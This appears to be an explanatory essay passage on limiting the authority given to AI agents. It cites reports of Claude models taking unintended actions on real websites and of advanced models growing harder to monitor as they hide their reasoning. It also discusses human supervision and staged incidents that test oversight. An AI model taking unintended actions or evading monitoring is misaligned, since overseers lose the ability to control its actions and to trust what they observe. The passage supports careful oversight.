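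Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Both reports make it reasonable to want more than good average performance before giving such a system control of something important, though neither shows that these systems have harmful aims of their own.

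People also delegate to colleagues whose motives they can't inspect. They limit what each colleague can do alone and extend trust gradually. A company can treat an AI agent the same way, starting with tasks whose results somebody can check and undo. But colleagues differ from one another, while thousands of copies of one model may share a fault. The comparison therefore supports limited delegation, but not giving an agent broad authority just because it has done well on smaller tasks.

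Keeping a person in charge of such a system helps only if that person can control it, and people are often poor at supervising machines. Overconfidence makes some people refuse a safe machine, but it can also make others believe they can manage an unsafe one. A manager who overrates her staff's ability to stop an AI agent may give the agent too much authority, much as some drivers rely too heavily on partial automation. Before giving the agent control, she could stage some incidents to find out how many harmful actions her staff would stop.
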